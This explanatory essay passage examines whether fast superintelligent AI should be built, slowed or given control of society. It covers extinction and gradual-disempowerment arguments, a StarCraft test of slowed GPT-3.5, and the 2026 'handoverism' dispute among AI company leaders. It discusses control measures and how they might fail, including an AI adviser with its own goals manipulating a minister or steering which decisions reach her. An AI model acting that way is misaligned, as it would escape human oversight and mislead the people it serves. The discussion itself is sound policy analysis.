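This argument is convincing for contests that consist mostly of decisions, such as attacking and defending computer networks. It is less convincing where both sides must wait a year for a factory, since four days may be enough for the slower side to choose a site and approve the plans. The slower side could also use its four days to instruct its own fast machines, and the main question would then be whether it could still control them.

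### Reasons not to build it

People who accept that machines could become this fast draw very different conclusions. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *The Problem* (2025) with Bensinger, tanagrabeast and others, conclude that nobody should build superintelligent AI. *The Problem* observes that once people automate a mental task, computers generally end up doing it far better and faster. In the board game Go, for example, AI went within a year from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. Yudkowsky, Soares and their colleagues expect a superintelligence built with anything like current methods to pursue the wrong goals and cause human extinction, and they want governments to prevent it.

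This accepts the speed argument's first premise but rejects the fourth, that the machine's errors do less harm than the delay. Suppose, generously, that a well-behaved superintelligence would prevent all of the roughly 60 million deaths that occur each year. Waiting a year would then lose 60 million lives, or 0.75% of a world population of 8 billion. It would save more lives than it lost if the extra year of safety work reduced the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. Someone who thinks the chance is 50% and that research can reduce it should therefore wait, but someone who thinks it is 0.1% should not, at least if they count only people alive today. The disagreement is mostly about how large the danger is and whether more time would reduce it.

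### Competition without a takeover

Others worry that people could lose control even if no machine tried to take it. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues that competition between companies and between armies works like natural selection. AI systems differ, and developers copy the ones that get results. If systems with more freedom and less supervision get better results, they will spread even if everyone would prefer safer ones. Hendrycks suggests counteracting this by designing AI systems' motives carefully, restricting what they can do and building institutions that reward cooperation.

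In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues apply similar reasoning to whole societies. They expect AI to make better and faster decisions about investment and supplies, so companies that keep strict human oversight may become uncompetitive. Closer supervision may not help, because AI would work too fast and on too large a scale for people to follow.

Kulveit and colleagues' larger point is that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people's work, as well as because people can vote, strike and refuse to buy things. About 60% of US national income has gone to labour for more than a century. If AI did the work, people would have less money to spend, and strikes and boycotts would have less effect. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens, and those companies could use their wealth to influence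 the laws meant to restrain them. Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a plausible, concrete plan to stop this, and that making each AI system do what its designer wants wouldn't be enough.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this account includes only the feedback that would make the problem worse. People who see their influence disappearing could slow it by organising, forming political movements and refusing to use the technology. Jedlička borrows a comparison from the history of warfare, in which an invention opens a door but people decide whether to go through it. He thinks fear of what AI might become could cause large social conflicts before that AI arrives.

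*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace of development on 12 September 2026. Rivals can evidently agree in public that they are going too fast, but an endorsement doesn't bind anyone. Anthropic says in the filing for its stock market listing that each new version of Claude directly speeds up work on the next, and that Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to its code that same month (*Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*, The Straits Times, 2026).

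### Running AI more slowly

If speed is the problem, developers could run a capable model on slower hardware, much as factories slow a robot while someone works beside it. The model would reach the same answers more slowly, giving people or weaker AI systems time to check its work.

One supporter of this idea tested how slowness affects play in StarCraft II, a computer game in which players build armies and fight in real time. GPT-3.5, an older language model, received written descriptions of the game and replied with orders. It played against the weakest of the game's built-in programs. The experimenter added a delay to each of the model's responses and ran ten games at each setting.

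| Time per response | Games the model won |
|---|---|
| 6 seconds | 10 |
| 12 seconds | 10 |
| 18 seconds | 9 |
| 25 seconds | 7 |
| 31 seconds | 2 |
| 37 seconds | 0 |

The model was equally capable throughout. It had won about half its games against a much stronger program when the game paused for its answers. With long delays it still made sensible plans, but it lost its buildings before it could carry them out. But doubling the response time from 6 to 12 seconds made no difference, because the model was still fast enough for this opponent. The results suggest that better judgement may not compensate once slowness makes decisions late, though they come from only ten games per setting.

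The experimenter doesn't claim that slow hardware would contain a superintelligence for ever, since it might eventually gain access to faster computers. Critics of slowing the machine also say that a person with unlimited time might not understand a superintelligence's plans, just as a chimpanzee with a million years to think would not discover relativity. Slowing the machine helps only if the person could follow its reasoning given enough time.

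A limit on speed would also need a limit on the number of copies. Suppose an AI works 1,000 times faster than a person. In an eight-hour day it produces 8,000 hours of work, or about four years' worth for one employee, and no reviewer could read it all. Slowing it a thousandfold reduces the output to one person's daily work. But if the company then runs 1,000 slow copies, they together produce 8,000 hours of work a day again. A company that limited both speed and copies would fall behind any rival that didn't, so this proposal also depends on agreement or regulation.

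### Handing over by choice

Some people would deliberately put AI in charge if they could first establish that it was benevolent. In *Handing over humanity*, an essay critical of this view, Teslo (2026) quotes the blogger Scott Alexander. Alexander writes that if people built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned (that it wanted what was good for them), he would rather let it choose humanity's direction. Teslo asks how anyone could establish that an AI was aligned, and when most of humanity would have agreed to let it choose. She also reports meeting an AI developer who didn't want this outcome but saw no other option once superintelligence existed.

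Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, calls the expectation that AI will take over running society a "silent consensus". In an October lecture covered by The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said that people in the industry share this expectation because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good, and he urged his audience to reject the consensus. He later published a version of the lecture, *The Silent Consensus* (2026), as his own view rather than OpenAI's.

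Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, argues that every alternative he knows to handing control to AI is worse or unstable, except not building superintelligent AI. He discusses Boaz Barak's proposal to use AI to monitor other AI, and to keep trustworthy systems ahead of untrustworthy ones so that people stay in control. That would require a limit on the pace of progress, and Mowshowitz says Barak doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one.

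### The dispute of November 2026

Two leaders at AI companies took up these arguments in November 2026, without naming Anthropic. Early in the month Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that offering people a cure for cancer in exchange for "all agency and control and voice in the future" was a terrible sales pitch. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI.

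Three days later, the news site Axios published *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026). Citing unnamed people familiar with the company's internal discussions, Mills reported that some Anthropic employees agreed among themselves that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems once it is safe. She also noted that Dario Amodei had told The New York Times in February that people would want AI to take over where lives or safety were at stake. In a 2024 essay, he had described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people. But Mills added that he had also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson said Amodei had often spoken in favour of human control,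 and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

Amodei answered the same day. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and said that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, Newsweek, 2026) reports that he compared government by AI to autocracy. He argued that even if a central authority could decide more efficiently, that wouldn't justify giving up self-determination. Open Magazine's *Anthropic CEO Warns Against Human Surrender to AI, Backs Democratic Governance* reports that he called government by AI a "terrible idea", the same phrase Castro quotes from Altman.

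Anthropic's CEO distinguished governing from completing a task. His examples of tasks were driving a car, designing a cancer drug and writing software from start to finish (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). He thought giving AI more freedom in such work was often desirable and would save many lives. He made an exception for AI that builds its own successors, and said Anthropic didn't expect it to be safe for Claude to do this fully autonomously. According to The Straits Times, he didn't say where the limit should be.

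Amodei also accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, agreed with that criticism. Axios stood by its report.

Amodei's denial doesn't contradict everything in that report, because he was describing his own views and much of the report was about his employees' views. Mowshowitz found the denial consistent with Amodei's earlier public statements. Williams (2026) argues in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* that one can reasonably infer from Amodei's writing that he supports a handover, and that other Anthropic leaders have been more explicit. Lovely (2026) objects to Amodei's appeal to democracy in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, because nobody voted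 for companies to build machines that replace people. That criticism applies equally to OpenAI and Meta.

### Advice and authority

Much of this dispute has little to do with speed. Supporters of a handover told Mills that once AI can demonstrably prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to give it control becomes irrational or even unethical. They compared it to self-driving cars, which they said people should use once statistics prove them safer. This argument is about the quality of decisions, so it would apply even to a machine no faster than a person. It also doesn't establish who should have authority. A passenger in a self-driving car still chooses where to go, and a surgeon who knows far more than the patient still needs the patient's consent.

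In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) complains that politics is slow, comparing legislatures to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. But he accepts that governments often have good reasons for moving slowly, and his complaint is compatible with keeping them in charge.

A fast AI adviser can remove most of the delay without making the decision. Suppose a minister's staff need 2,000 hours to analyse a problem, and she then takes eight hours to read their advice and choose. An AI that works 1,000 times faster does the analysis in two hours, so the whole process takes 10 hours instead of 2,008. Letting the AI choose as well would reduce it to about two. The adviser makes the process about 200 times faster, while removing the minister makes it only about five times faster still. That further saving matters only if the decision is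 due between two and 10 hours after the work starts.

This arrangement weakens as the number of decisions grows. With 100 recommendations a day, the minister has less than five minutes for each, and her approval becomes nominal. She could delegate most of them and keep the few that set overall direction, as ministers already do with their officials. But someone has to decide which ones are important, and if the AI does that too, it controls which decisions reach her.

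A minister may also be unable to judge the advice an AI gives her. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that within 5 to 20 years people will no longer understand finance, politics or science. The minister could compare recommendations from several AI systems, but they might all make the same mistakes. An AI adviser with goals of its own could also persuade her of almost anything if it could test a thousand phrasings of a recommendation before she finished reading the first line.

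Competition also puts pressure on the arrangement, because a rival government that lets its AI choose can act in two hours, while the minister is still reading. Amodei's distinction between governing and doing tasks becomes harder to maintain if AI does every task in a ministry, from forecasting to enforcement. The minister could still reject its advice, but she would need somebody else to do the work. Kulveit and colleagues expect employers to stop investing in human skills even before AI can replace them. A government that wanted to be able to dismiss its AI would have to keep training and paying officials it didn't currently need.
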